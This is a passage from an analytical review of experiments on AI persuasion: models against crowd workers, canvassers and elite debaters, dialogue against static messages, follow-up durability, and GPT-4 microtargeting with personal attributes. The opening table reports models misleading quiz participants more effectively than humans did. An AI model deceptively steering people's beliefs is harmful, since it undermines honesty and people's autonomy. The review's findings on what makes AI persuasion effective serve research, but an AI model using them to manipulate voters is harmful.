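| Human (first experiment) | 59.3% | 89.8% | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek v3 (second experiment) | 62.6% | 91.9% | 34.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first experiment) | 67.2% | 94.0% | 40.0% |

The revision concludes that DeepSeek was better than humans at misleading people but not at helping them. This is weaker evidence than the result for Claude, because participants weren't randomly assigned to DeepSeek or a human. They came from different recruitment rounds and might have differed in how much they knew or how readily they took advice. The new solo arm does show that DeepSeek raised accuracy by 8.3 points when truthful and lowered it by 17.5 when deceptive, compared with people working alone. But a third of the questions were new, so even these figures aren't fully comparable with those for human persuaders in the first experiment.

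The revised claim is better. One model beat crowd workers with a modest bonus, under time pressure, on questions where most people had no stake in the answer. It was still unclear whether the model would have beaten a skilled persuader.

### Five classes of human against the same opponent

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared AI with five classes of human persuader. All but the first would be expected to persuade better than random crowd workers. In Studies 1 to 3, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions, using three items scored from 0 to 100. The researchers then connected them at random with an AI or a human who argued for the position. Conversations lasted between 2 and 10 turns, with a median of 6 turns and 14 minutes, and participants didn't learn whether their partner was human. Afterwards they rated the position again.

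An active control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. ChatGPT-4o did not try to persuade them of anything, unlike the AI that argued for cats, so the estimates for both AI and human persuaders include any general effect of being argued with.

The human classes differed in much more than talent.

| Human class | Persuaders | Base pay per hour | Preparation | Effect against control (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
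|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, about 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 3 weeks' notice, 8 paid hours of research, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | £30 | The same, plus about 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

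The random laypeople worked on terms copied from the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, including a £10 bonus for the best tenth. The weakest benchmark in this study therefore corresponds to the group that Liu and colleagues call "incentivized humans".

The selected laypeople had come through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. The canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters also voted on which ten positions everyone would argue for, so they chose issues on which they expected to do well. All classes except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters and selected laypeople also earned a bonus for each conversation, which was larger the more effective they were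 relative to the AI.

The AI's effect stays at about 12.9 points across the first four rows, and its lead nearly halves because the human persuaders get better down the table. Random laypeople achieved 36% of the AI's effect and elite debaters 64%. Quoting "AI's advantage over humans" from this study without specifying which humans could therefore misstate it by a factor of two.

The AI lead in the last row comes from a model that estimates the AI's effect in each study separately. In that model, the AI led the uncoached debaters by 6.0 points instead of 4.6, so coaching narrowed the gap from 6.0 to 4.1. Comparing 4.6 with 4.1 would understate the change.

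The control group's mean cancels out when the AI's effect is compared with that of human persuaders, but without a control group we wouldn't know that random laypeople persuade at all. Their effect was nearly five points, which makes the AI's lead over them more impressive than a lead over people who had no effect.

The table shows that better-prepared humans do better, but not why. Selected laypeople outperformed random ones by 2.5 points, but the tournament picked out talented people, gave them practice and raised their pay, so the effects of these changes can't be separated. The canvassers had by far the highest hourly rate and the most experience, but did no better than the tournament winners. Their experience came largely from a different kind of work, so this result may reflect how well their skills transfer to a chat window more than the value of experience.

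### Could one exceptional person win?

A group's average can hide an exceptionally persuasive member. The small number of writers seriously weakened the comparison with political consultants, and the same worry applies here to 19 canvassers or 56 debaters.

The choice of individual persuaders matters much less. The estimated standard deviation of true persuasiveness among people of the same class was only about 0.7 points. With 19 people, that adds a standard error of 0.7 / √19, or 0.16 points, which is small compared with the lead of 5.9 points.

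The researchers also estimated each person's effect separately in the first two studies, counting the coached debaters once before and once after coaching. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, about 4 points below the AI's. The method pulls each person's estimate towards the class average, which is sensible when someone has had only ten or twenty conversations but makes outliers look less exceptional. Without this adjustment, three people scored above the AI by a margin that would be significant on its own. If all the humans had been exactly as persuasive as the AI, chance alone would have produced about 16 such results.

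The AI also led on each of the ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% across the classes of human persuaders.

Dropout is a smaller concern here than in many chatbot studies. Between 4% and 5% of matched participants left without a final answer, and in the first two studies fewer dropped out of the AI and control arms than the human arms. The AI remained ahead even in a worst-case calculation that assumed the extra dropouts were the people who would most have favoured the humans.

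### Coaching the humans

The strongest attempt to improve the human persuaders' performance came in Study 2, when 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have said at any point.

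The human persuaders learned to imitate the AI. Their messages became 19% longer, and the number of checkable factual claims in each conversation rose by 54%, from about 3 to about 4.6. Their persuasiveness rose by an estimated 1.0 points (interval −0.5 to 2.5), but this increase could be due to chance.

After eight hours of coaching, the debaters knew what works on online participants but still trailed by 4.1 points. This weakens the suspicion that they had lost merely because they lacked that knowledge. It doesn't prove that training can't close the gap, because eight hours is a short time to change habits formed over an average of nine years of competitive debating.

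### Slowing the AI down

A difference in speed could explain much of this. In Study 1 the debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words, while the AI replied in less than a second with an average of 294 words.

Study 2 therefore included a constrained AI that had to write at human speed and length. A random delay, averaging 92 seconds, took care of the speed. Length was more troublesome, because models told to write about 51 words tended to overshoot or undershoot. The researchers corrected this by resetting the instruction every day:

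next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned sample already collected. If E is 51 words and the model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of the sample, the next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words. The method matches the averages, but individual messages can still be longer or shorter.

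The constrained AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the ordinary AI. It differed from the coached debaters by 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

Someone who wants to play down the AI's lead could call this the first fair contest, because both sides wrote the same amount at the same pace. A reader impressed by the lead could reply that this constraint removed the ability under study.

The fairness argument has some merit, because the platform's rules caused part of the speed gap in the experiment. Nobody could copy and paste, and human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for their partner's reply. These rules kept AI-written text out of the human arm. But a volunteer who texts voters for a campaign can have a dozen prepared answers ready to paste, each as long as anything the AI writes. None of the studies included a human with a library of prepared text, which would be the counterpart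 to the constrained AI.

The comparison was also less equal than the matched averages suggest. Conversations with the constrained AI averaged 6.4 turns, and those with the coached debaters averaged 4.7. Multiplying turns by words per turn gives about 350 words per conversation for the AI and 280 for the debaters. The constrained AI also made about 12 checkable claims, compared with 4.6 for the debaters. If anything, the debaters achieved the same effect with fewer words and claims.

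This last comparison complicates the researchers' explanation that the AI wins by supplying more factual claims. Across conditions, the number of claims does predict persuasive effect very well (R² = 0.89). Participants also rated the constrained AI's arguments, and how much they had learned from it, about 12 points lower than the ordinary AI's, while their sense of being understood fell by only 7 points. But the ordinary AI made about 37 claims per conversation, the constrained AI 12 and the humans 4.6, so if only the number of claims mattered, the constrained AI should have been more persuasive than the humans. With the constrained AI included in the analysis, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at the same number of claims, just short of significance (interval −0.1 to 3.0). The number of claims probably explains much of the AI's lead, but skilled humans seem to get more persuasion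 out of each claim.

Liu and colleagues suggested that Claude succeeded in their quiz because it sounded more certain, using more words like "absolutely" and "definitely". This explanation doesn't carry over to policy arguments. In the newer study, the AI used fewer such words than the humans did, and adjusting for them left its lead intact.

The constraint both shortened the AI's messages and slowed its replies, so the study can't separate the two effects. Short messages carry less information, while long waits may bore people, and enjoyment did fall by about 6 points. Testing one AI that wrote short messages instantly and another that wrote long messages slowly would distinguish these effects. The researchers also told the AI to persuade by providing information, which earlier work had found best for an AI with unlimited space. A different strategy might have worked better with 50 words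 per reply.

For a campaign choosing between hiring debaters and using a chatbot, the relevant figure is the unconstrained AI's 4.1-point lead, because nobody would deploy a chatbot that waits a minute and a half before each reply. The 0.0 figure helps explain that lead, but it is not evidence that expert humans are as persuasive as AI.

Speed does not explain the AI's advantage over every group of people. When constrained to the pace and length of an elite debater, the AI matched people who were 9.7 points more persuasive than the control conversation. Random laypeople were only 4.7 points more persuasive than the control. The constrained AI would therefore still beat an average crowd worker by around 5 points, though this estimate combines results from two studies.

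### Text, strangers and other limits

All of these conversations took place in writing. At the door, canvassers can also rely on their voice, their face and people's reluctance to shut the door on them, so the 6.9 points they achieved in a chat window don't measure their effect in person. The paper acknowledges this but cites earlier experiments in which political messages on video were only slightly more persuasive than the same messages in print. Those messages were recorded, however, and being face to face might add more to a live conversation.

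The persuaders were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade. Much real persuasion happens between friends, relatives, or doctors and their patients, and trust built over years could easily matter more than 240 extra words per message. Experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians might also do better than any of the five classes.

Participants were paid members of an online panel who had agreed to a long chat, often several times. The AI's lead held in participants' first sessions and in nearly all the subgroups the researchers examined. People who would never agree to such a conversation are missing from every arm, so the study can't show which persuader would be better at persuading them, or at getting them to talk in the first place.

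### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, and 2,782 people from Studies 1 to 3 re-rated the same policy positions, most of them after about ten months. The table gives effects in points relative to the control conversation, with 95% intervals for the follow-up.

| | Immediately | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |
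| AI minus humans | 5.6 | 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4) |

About 14% of the AI's effect remained, which is remarkable for a single 15-minute conversation. The human effect was no longer detectable, but its interval reaches 1.9 points, so human persuasion may well have had a lasting effect that the study was too small to detect.

One objection to the main result is that people who cannot keep up with a stream of long messages might give in, then change their minds back once they have had time to think. If so, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders' effect, but the follow-up showed no sign of this.

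For someone choosing between persuaders, the more important finding is that the gap between AI and humans shrank from 5.6 points on the day to 1.5 points within a year. The initial gap matters to a campaign talking to voters in the last week before an election, while the later one should matter more to a movement trying to change lasting attitudes. The follow-up wasn't in the study's original plan, and because it pooled all the human classes, it doesn't show whether the debaters' effects lasted longer than those of random laypeople. In the separate donation experiment, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations about four and a half months later.

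### Averaging over unlike humans

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, by Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, pooled 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans was a Hedges' g of 0.02, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Hedges' g is Cohen's d with a small correction for sample size, so this is one fiftieth of a standard deviation, a negligible difference.

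The 12 estimates vary far more than chance would explain. The analysis reports an I² of 76%, meaning that about three quarters of the variation between estimates reflects real differences between the experiments. An average of zero can therefore come from AI being more persuasive than humans in some comparisons and less persuasive in others, so it doesn't show that the two are equally persuasive or that the debater study is an outlier.

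Only three of the 12 pooled estimates involve a live human persuader, and they cover 1,308 people, or 8% of the total. The human comparisons in the pool include Liu and colleagues' quiz partners and the human opponents from the GPT-4 debates, who had no reward for persuading. They also include essays on smoking and guns by crowd workers, and covert propaganda from Russia and Iran. In two of the three largest experiments, which supplied 48% of all participants, the human side was a campaign video or an advertisement.

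Each estimate is a difference between an AI effect *a* and a human effect *h*. The pooled result is therefore

weighted average of (*a* − *h*) = weighted average of *a* − weighted average of *h*

and the second term depends on which humans researchers happened to choose. The leads in the debater study show how much this could matter. If nine experiments used random laypeople and one used elite debaters, a simple average of the AI's leads would be (9 × 8.2 + 4.6) / 10, or 7.8 points. With nine debater experiments and one lay experiment, it would be 5.0. The AI would be the same in both cases. Neither average describes its lead over any group of people that exists, and the next experiment with a new kind of human would change it again.

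A meta-analysis can deal with such variety by testing which features of the studies go with larger effects. Hölbling and colleagues tested the AI model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or sent a single message. None of these features describes the human persuaders, and none made a significant difference on its own. An analysis combining all three appeared to explain 82% of the variation in effects. But it estimated six parameters from 12 data points, and it implied that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are more persuasive than GPT-4 once the other features are taken into account. Hölbling and colleagues warn that the analysis may have fitted noise, which seems the most likely explanation.

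The studies also measured different outcomes. Some measured changes in opinion, and one measured answers to quiz questions. Another asked readers how effective a message seemed, which is a poor guide to whether it changes anyone's mind.

The search for studies ended on 22 May 2025, and the newest model in the pool is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Conversations in the debater study began that October and used models up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The two results are compatible because they concern different AIs and mostly different kinds of human benchmark. A new meta-analysis would be more informative if it reported a separate estimate for each kind of benchmark, even if some estimates rested on a single study.

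## Static text against dialogue

To measure how much a model's ability to reply adds to its persuasiveness, researchers compare conversations with the model to a static message it wrote. Both conditions have the same author and argue for the same position, so the main intended difference is that the model can respond to participants in only one of them. Comparing a chatbot with a champion debater doesn't isolate this effect, because both can respond.

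There are good reasons to expect dialogue to be more persuasive than static text. A chatbot can respond to the objections a reader raises, while the writer of a static text has to guess them. Having to type a reply may also make the reader think harder about the issue, which psychologists call elaboration. According to the Elaboration Likelihood Model, an influential theory of persuasion, people who think hard about an argument can change their minds more, and for longer. But they may also think of counterarguments, so the theory doesn't guarantee that dialogue will be more persuasive.

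### What changes along with the chance to reply

A conversation also differs from a static message in length, time, number of facts and effort. The UK experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues used static messages of about 200 words, which most adults can read in under a minute. Their conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the model sent about seven messages in each, which left room for more facts. Conversations also take more effort because participants have to write replies, whereas they can skim a static message.

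All of this counts towards the measured advantage of dialogue, so the comparison alone can't show that interactivity makes AI persuasive. A text as long and as full of facts as the conversation might have been just as persuasive.

### The UK experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 and published the results in *Science*. The experiments involved 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. The 19 models argued for 707 positions. Ten of these came from opinion polls and were used in part of the first experiment, and the other 697 covered most areas of British politics.

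In the study's third experiment, 5% of participants read a static message by GPT-4.5, 5% were in the control group, and the rest had political conversations with one of several models. The comparison between GPT-4.5's messages and its conversations rests on about 3,550 people, which is still a large experiment but only about a twentieth of the study's headline sample size.

The article describes the control group only as having no persuasive conversation, which could mean that they had no conversation at all. The supplement shows that in the second and third experiments they talked with a model about one of eight non-political topics: dogs, cats, working in an office, working at home, digital books, physical books, iPhones or Android phones. This is an active control, and using eight topics limits the bias if one of them affects political opinions. The two topics about where people work are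 the closest to a policy question.

The control chat is a better comparison for the dialogue arm than for the static arm, whose readers never talked with a chatbot. If chatting makes people a little more agreeable, comparing the static arm with this control will slightly understate the message's effect, and the measured advantage of dialogue over static text will include the effect of that agreeableness.

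The table gives the results in points on the 0–100 scale. For the last two columns, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the conversation directly with the static message.

| Model | Static message minus control | Dialogue minus static message | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.1 | 2.94 | 1.45 to 4.43 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.9 | 3.60 | 2.55 to 4.65 |

The gains hardly change (to 3.09 and 3.44) when the researchers fill in missing final answers with people's starting attitudes, so dropout is unlikely to explain them.

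Hackenburg and colleagues also express the gains as percentages, 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues gave these percentages without the static effects they refer to, but a reader could recover them by division:

2.94 / 0.41 = 7.2 points
3.60 / 0.52 = 6.9 points

A single short message moved opinion by about 7 points, roughly two thirds as much as a whole conversation. The final version of the paper confirms this figure for GPT-4.5 but gives 6.1 points for GPT-4o. For GPT-4o, the conversation's advantage of 2.94 points over the message is 48% of 6.1, not the reported 41%. The 41% may come from a different analysis of the same data, so the difference in points is safer to quote.

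The instructions also differed slightly between the two arms. For each conversation in the third experiment, the researchers randomly picked one of eight persuasive strategies, such as telling stories or presenting evidence. They list no such strategies for the static messages, which apparently came from a plain instruction to persuade in about 200 words. Some strategies did better than a plain instruction and others did worse, so it is unclear which arm this difference favoured. To remove another imbalance, the researchers excluded the GPT-4.5 conversations in which a second model picked the most persuasive of 20 possible replies, because the static messages had no such help.

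A conversation can also be less persuasive than a static message. Hackenburg and colleagues discarded conversations by six small models when selecting data to train later models, because talking with any of the six had been less persuasive on average than reading GPT-4o's static message. The largest of the six, Qwen1.5-14B, has 14 billion parameters. The small models' ability to respond to what people wrote evidently mattered less than the better quality of GPT-4o's writing.

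### One month later

Participants in the first experiment answered the same questions again a month later. The supplement gives the following effects for GPT-4o, in points relative to the control group, among people who answered both times.

| | Immediately | After one month |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 8.80 | 3.17 |
| Static message | 6.05 | 3.00 |

The static message kept half of its effect, and the dialogue kept just over a third. The advantage of dialogue over the static message fell by 2.84 points (interval 0.47 to 5.21), from 2.94 to 0.10. The best estimate is that almost none of the advantage remained, but the published standard errors imply a margin of nearly 2 points around that estimate, so a real advantage of a point or more could have survived.

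One possible reason is that people who have just spent nine minutes with a persuader give more agreeable answers for a short time. Another is that they forget most of the additional facts and remember one or two main arguments, which readers of the short message also saw. The result may also be partly due to chance, since it comes from one model and ten issues.

To match the total immediate effect of GPT-4.5's conversations, a campaign would need 52% more people to read the model's message than to take part in the conversations. Based on GPT-4o's results after a month, it would need only 6% more. A campaign should easily get that many extra people to read a text, because reading takes much less effort than a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues consider it unclear whether people outside a survey would keep up long political conversations with an AI.

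### Two American experiments without a gain

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports the main evidence on the other side, from two experiments run in May 2024. One, with 1,862 Americans, was about immigration, and the other, with 1,819, was about how far teachers should bring their political views into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each participant's position. Participants who began neutral were supposed to hear a randomly chosen side, but because of a programming error, those in the immigration experiment all heard the liberal side.

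There were four persuasive arms:

- a generic message
- a message tailored to the participant's background and views
- a conversation of six turns in which the model argued directly
- a conversation of six turns in the style of motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that gets people to talk themselves into a change

The researchers had predicted that persuasiveness would rise in this order, with the generic message weakest and the motivational interview strongest.

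The two messages and the direct conversation shifted opinions by similar amounts, roughly 2.5 to 4 points compared with the control. The motivational interview, which was expected to be the most persuasive, was often the weakest and had no significant effect on immigration opinions.

Being asked about their opinions by a machine doesn't seem to move people much. The interview did poorly, and because the model was instructed not to introduce new arguments, participants received plenty of interaction but little else. Hackenburg and colleagues got a similar result with deep canvassing, a strategy in which the model draws out the person's views before arguing. It was less persuasive than the plain instruction.

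These experiments dealt with the control group more carefully than the UK ones. One control group read a message about board games and another had a six-turn chat about board games, so each format had a placebo of its own. With both, researchers can measure the gain from dialogue free of any general effect of chatting:

gain = [M(political chat) − M(board-game chat)] − [M(political message) − M(board-game message)]

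The two control groups did not differ significantly, and the researchers merged them. This suggests that a chat on a harmless topic does little by itself to change political opinions, which is mildly reassuring about the UK study.

Besides being interactive, both conversational arms gave GPT-4 the participant's background information, which the generic message did not use. The tailored message used the same information, so it is the fairer benchmark for both arms, though the conclusion is the same with either benchmark.

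There was one hint that conversation matters for something other than opinions. Participants' ratings of people on the other side as reasonable and worthy of respect rose significantly after the conversations about schools, but not after the messages or the conversations about immigration. The researchers point out that the model often argued for tolerance in the conversations about schools, so the topic could be responsible.

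### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in nearly everything that could affect the result.

| | UK experiments | American experiments |
|---|---|---|
| People compared | About 3,550 for GPT-4.5 | Just over 300 per arm in each experiment |
| Issues | 10 for GPT-4o, 697 for GPT-4.5 | Immigration, politics in schools |
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 | GPT-4 |
| Conversation | 2 to 10 turns, average 7 turns and 9 minutes | 6 turns, a few minutes at most |
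| Position argued | Assigned regardless of the person's view | Opposed to the person's view, if she had one |
| Effect of a static message | 6.1 and 6.9 points | Roughly 2.5 to 4 points |
| Gain from dialogue | 2.94 and 3.60 points | None detected |

Sample size can't be the whole explanation. The American researchers calculate that they could detect differences between treatments of more than about 1.5 points, so they should have detected a gain of 3 points like the one found in the UK.

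The American and British results are compatible if the gain from dialogue is proportional to the static message's effect. The American static messages were about half as persuasive as the British ones. If dialogue adds 41% to 52% to a static message's effect, it would have added between 1.0 and 2.1 points in the American experiments, and much of that range is near or below the smallest effect they could detect. Neither study shows whether the gain is proportional or a fixed number of points. To find out, researchers would need to test both formats on easy and difficult issues.

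The smaller American effects are a little surprising. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people who initially disagreed with the position moved more than average (15.2 points compared with 9.4), and nearly three quarters of the American participants heard arguments against their existing view. The most likely reason is the choice of issues. Americans have already heard a lot about immigration, so one more argument adds little, while many of the 697 British positions were probably on subjects people seldom think about.

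The conversations had about the same number of turns but differed in how long they took. If the American ones lasted only a few minutes, the model presumably had less opportunity to add anything that a static message would have left out. British participants could also stop after two turns or continue to ten, so those who were interested had longer conversations. Comparing the long British conversations with the short ones would be a poor test of whether length matters, because the participants who stayed may have been more persuadable from the start.

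A newer model could account for some of the gain. Two versions of GPT-4o less than eight months apart differed by about 3 points in conversation, which is as large as the difference between the two formats. But a better model should also write better static messages, so the gap between the formats would not necessarily grow.

The instructions are a more plausible explanation. In the direct conversations, GPT-4 was told to use tactics from research on persuasion and to imitate how ordinary citizens try to persuade each other, which they don't usually do by reciting one study after another. Some of the British conversations used instructions that called for something close to such a recital, and these increased persuasion by 2.29 points more than a plain instruction did. That difference is nearly as large as the whole advantage of GPT-4o's conversations over its static message. A chatbot that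 imitates ordinary citizens may gain little from a longer conversation, because it won't use the extra time to present evidence.

The American researchers checked whether the formats made the same arguments by having GPT-4o summarize the core argument of each text in one sentence. The summaries overlapped strongly across the four arms, but they were too short to show how many supporting facts each text included.

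Hackenburg and colleagues write that their results "conclusively demonstrate" the greater immediate impact of conversation. That is a fair claim about conversations of this kind compared with 200-word messages. The results don't show that chat is more persuasive than text in general, and the American experiments are a good reason to doubt that it always is.

### Would a longer text do as well?

The most promising alternative explanation for dialogue's advantage is that conversations contain more facts. Across the strategies Hackenburg and colleagues tried, each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (interval 0.23 to 0.38). If the same rate applied to the difference between formats, GPT-4o's conversations would have needed about 10 more claims than the static message to account for their 2.94-point lead (2.94 / 0.30), and GPT-4.5's would have needed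 12 more.

The average conversation in the study contained 5.6 claims. Even if the static messages had contained none, the difference would explain at most 1.7 points at 0.30 points per claim, which is a little over half of GPT-4o's lead and a little under half of GPT-4.5's. A 200-word argument for a policy will normally contain a few facts. If it contains three, the difference is 2.6 claims, or 0.8 points, about a quarter of either lead. By this estimate, a longer static text would capture part of the gain from dialogue, but most of the gain would remain.

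The estimate is crude. The figure of 5.6 is an average over many models, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 may have made more claims. The rate of 0.30 comes from comparing instructions, and the instruction that produced the most claims also told the model to correct misconceptions and explain difficult points with analogies. If these helped, a fact alone adds less than 0.30 points. The tenth fact in an essay may also add very little, because many readers will have stopped by then.

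Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all their conditions, and 75% among models that companies had trained for release. These percentages describe differences in persuasiveness among conversations, so they don't measure how much of the gap between a conversation and a static message comes from facts.

In the debating study, the AI was 4.2 points less persuasive when it had to write as briefly and slowly as a human, even though it could still reply. This suggests that the amount of text matters within a conversation.

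### Separating the text from the replies

The simplest remedy is a length-matched text. Researchers count the words and claims the model produces in an average conversation and ask it for an essay with the same number of each. But participants may skip to the end of an essay of several hundred words, whereas in a conversation they have to respond to each short message before they see the next. If they do skip, the essay group will read fewer words than the conversation group, even though both were shown the same number.

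Altay, Schwartz and colleagues (2022) came close to this design in *Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot*, an experiment that tried to improve attitudes to genetically modified food. One group used a chatbot, which predates modern language models and offered a menu of objections, each with a prepared answer. Another group saw all the same arguments at once. Both groups became much more favourable than a control group, and there was no evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive than the list. Hackenburg and colleagues cite this study for the theory that conversation is an especially persuasive format, but its comparison of formats didn't support the theory.

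The result is relevant because the content was the same in both arms. It is less informative about current chatbots, which can answer objections that nobody anticipated. The HPV trial is more informative about them because it used GPT-4o, which wrote about as many words as the leaflets contained and still had no advantage. However, the arms in that trial differed in author as well as format.

A study of unvaccinated social media users in Kenya and Nigeria found that a scripted Facebook chatbot that conversed with people raised their willingness and intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine more than one that delivered static messages in the style of public service announcements. The difference was especially large among those who had been most hesitant. One of the researchers describes the study in the Center for Global Development's *The US Just Changed Vaccine Guidance. Can AI Help Families Decide?*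 (2026). The researchers had first tested several replies to each common concern, and the conversational chatbot used the ones that worked best. They did not verify whether anyone got the vaccine.

Both groups dealt with a chatbot, so its novelty can't explain the difference. But the conversational chatbot used replies that the researchers had selected for effectiveness and matched them to each person's concern, while the static messages were announcements of a familiar kind. The study therefore supports using a carefully tested chatbot over a standard campaign message, which is useful for a health ministry to know. To show that the conversation itself made the difference, the researchers would have needed another group that received the same replies as a list.

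A transcript of another person's conversation offers a stricter test. Each participant who chats with the AI is paired with someone in the comparison group, who reads the AI's messages from that chat. Both see exactly the same text, even if the conversation ended early, but the reader can't reply and the AI's messages weren't written in response to the reader. Neither the UK nor the American experiments had such an arm.

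Adding one more group would show whether the effort of writing matters. Its members would read the transcript one message at a time and write a response to each, knowing that nobody will answer. The advantage of dialogue then splits into three steps:

M(dialogue) − M(short message)
= [M(transcript) − M(short message)]
\+ [M(transcript with writing) − M(transcript)]
\+ [M(dialogue) − M(transcript with writing)]

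The first step measures the effect of having more to read, the second of having to write, and the third of getting an answer. Only the third requires a chatbot. If the third effect is small, a campaign could have a model write one long text, show it in instalments and get most of the benefit of conversation at very little cost.

The third step still combines two things, because a reader of someone else's transcript gets no answers to his own questions and also has to read answers to objections he doesn't share. Researchers could reduce the second problem by pairing people who hold similar views for similar reasons. The UK participants wrote down their reasons before the conversation, so the researchers already had the information needed for such pairing.

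## Generic against personalized output

A model can tailor its arguments and tone to a reader without a conversation if it has her age, her party or the result of a personality test. Campaigns call this microtargeting, and it worries people because a model can write a separate message for every voter at almost no cost.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found that messages GPT-4 tailored with personal data raised agreement with a political position by 4.83 points compared with no message, while messages it wrote without personal data raised agreement by 6.20 points. The first figure alone doesn't show whether the data helped, because a no-message control leaves the effect of the whole text in the estimate, including everything that would have persuaded any reader.

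### What to subtract from a personalized message

To isolate the value of data about the reader, researchers need to compare personalized output with another persuasive message. The most direct comparison is with generic output, which the same model writes without that data. Some studies use a mis-targeted message, which the model has tailored to a different kind of person. A campaign might care most about the comparison with the single best message, the one that persuades best on average when everyone receives it.

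Suppose half of a campaign's audience is younger and half is older, and three messages have these invented effects, in points relative to no message.

| Message | Younger voters | Older voters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for younger voters | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Written for older voters | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Generic | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

If all voters receive the message for their own group, the average effect is (7 + 5) / 2, or 6 points. If they all receive the wrong one, it is 3 points. Personalization therefore gains 1.5 points over the generic message and 3 points over the mis-targeted one. The second figure is twice as large because it adds the harm of a bad match to the benefit of a good one:

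M(personalized) − M(mis-targeted)
= [M(personalized) − M(generic)]
\+ [M(generic) − M(mis-targeted)]

The mis-targeted comparison would show a gain even if personalized messages were no better than generic ones, as long as bad matches put people off. The single best message is the strictest benchmark here. A campaign that tested all three messages on everyone would choose the one for younger voters, which averages 5 points, and personalization would add only 1 point.

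One advantage of a mis-targeted arm is that its texts come from the same instructions as the personalized ones, so they should be similar in length and style. Generic texts come from a different instruction and may differ in ways other than personalization.

### Four issues and ten attributes

Hackenburg and Margetts ran an early experiment with 8,587 Americans, using GPT-4 as it was in July 2023. Participants first reported ten attributes, including age, religion, occupation, party and interest in politics. The researchers then randomly gave 64% of them a message tailored to one to nine of these attributes, 16% a generic message, and 10% a message tailored to attributes they didn't have. The remaining 10% read no message. Each message was about 200 words long and argued for one of four positions.

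The paper calls the generic arm "best message", but nobody had tested several messages and chosen the most effective one. The table gives each arm's effect in points relative to no message.

| Issue | Generic | Correctly targeted | Mis-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
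| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On NATO, the generic message beat the correctly targeted one by 2.75 points, so a campaign would have done better to send everyone the generic message. A study that compared only correctly targeted and mis-targeted messages would have made microtargeting look highly effective, because the correctly targeted messages were nearly six times as persuasive, a clearly significant difference.

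On digital privacy, by contrast, GPT-4's messages had the same effect whether it was given the reader's real attributes or incorrect ones. The renewable energy messages hardly changed anyone's mind, perhaps because nearly everyone already agreed with them.

Averaged over the issues, correctly targeted messages were 1.37 points less persuasive than generic ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3.6 to 0.9 points. Targeting may have helped a little, but a gain of several points looks unlikely for these issues and this model.

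The instructions also differed between the arms. For the targeted messages, GPT-4 had to pick arguments that suited the person while hiding the fact that it had any information about her. This could weaken a text even when the data are right. If *b* is the benefit of a good match, *h* the harm of a bad one and *c* the cost of tailoring as such, the averages give

correctly targeted − generic = *b* − *c* = −1.37
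correctly targeted − mis-targeted = *b* + *h* = 1.71

Two equations can't determine three quantities. If bad matches do no harm, for example, good ones add 1.71 points and tailoring subtracts 3.08. This doesn't matter to a campaign, which can't match messages to people without tailoring them and so only needs the net effect, *b* − *c*. Testing whether people respond to a good match would require another arm, perhaps one in which GPT-4 receives the targeting instructions with a description that fits everybody.

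Personalizing with more attributes did not clearly increase persuasion. Each additional attribute was associated with a 0.13-point increase (p = 0.20), or about 1 point for nine attributes compared with one.

### Advertisements for extraverts and introverts

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports that personalized messages written by ChatGPT had significantly more influence than "non-personalized messages", based on seven small studies with a total of 1,788 participants. However, nearly all of the evidence compares messages matched to the recipient with mismatched messages, not with generic ones.

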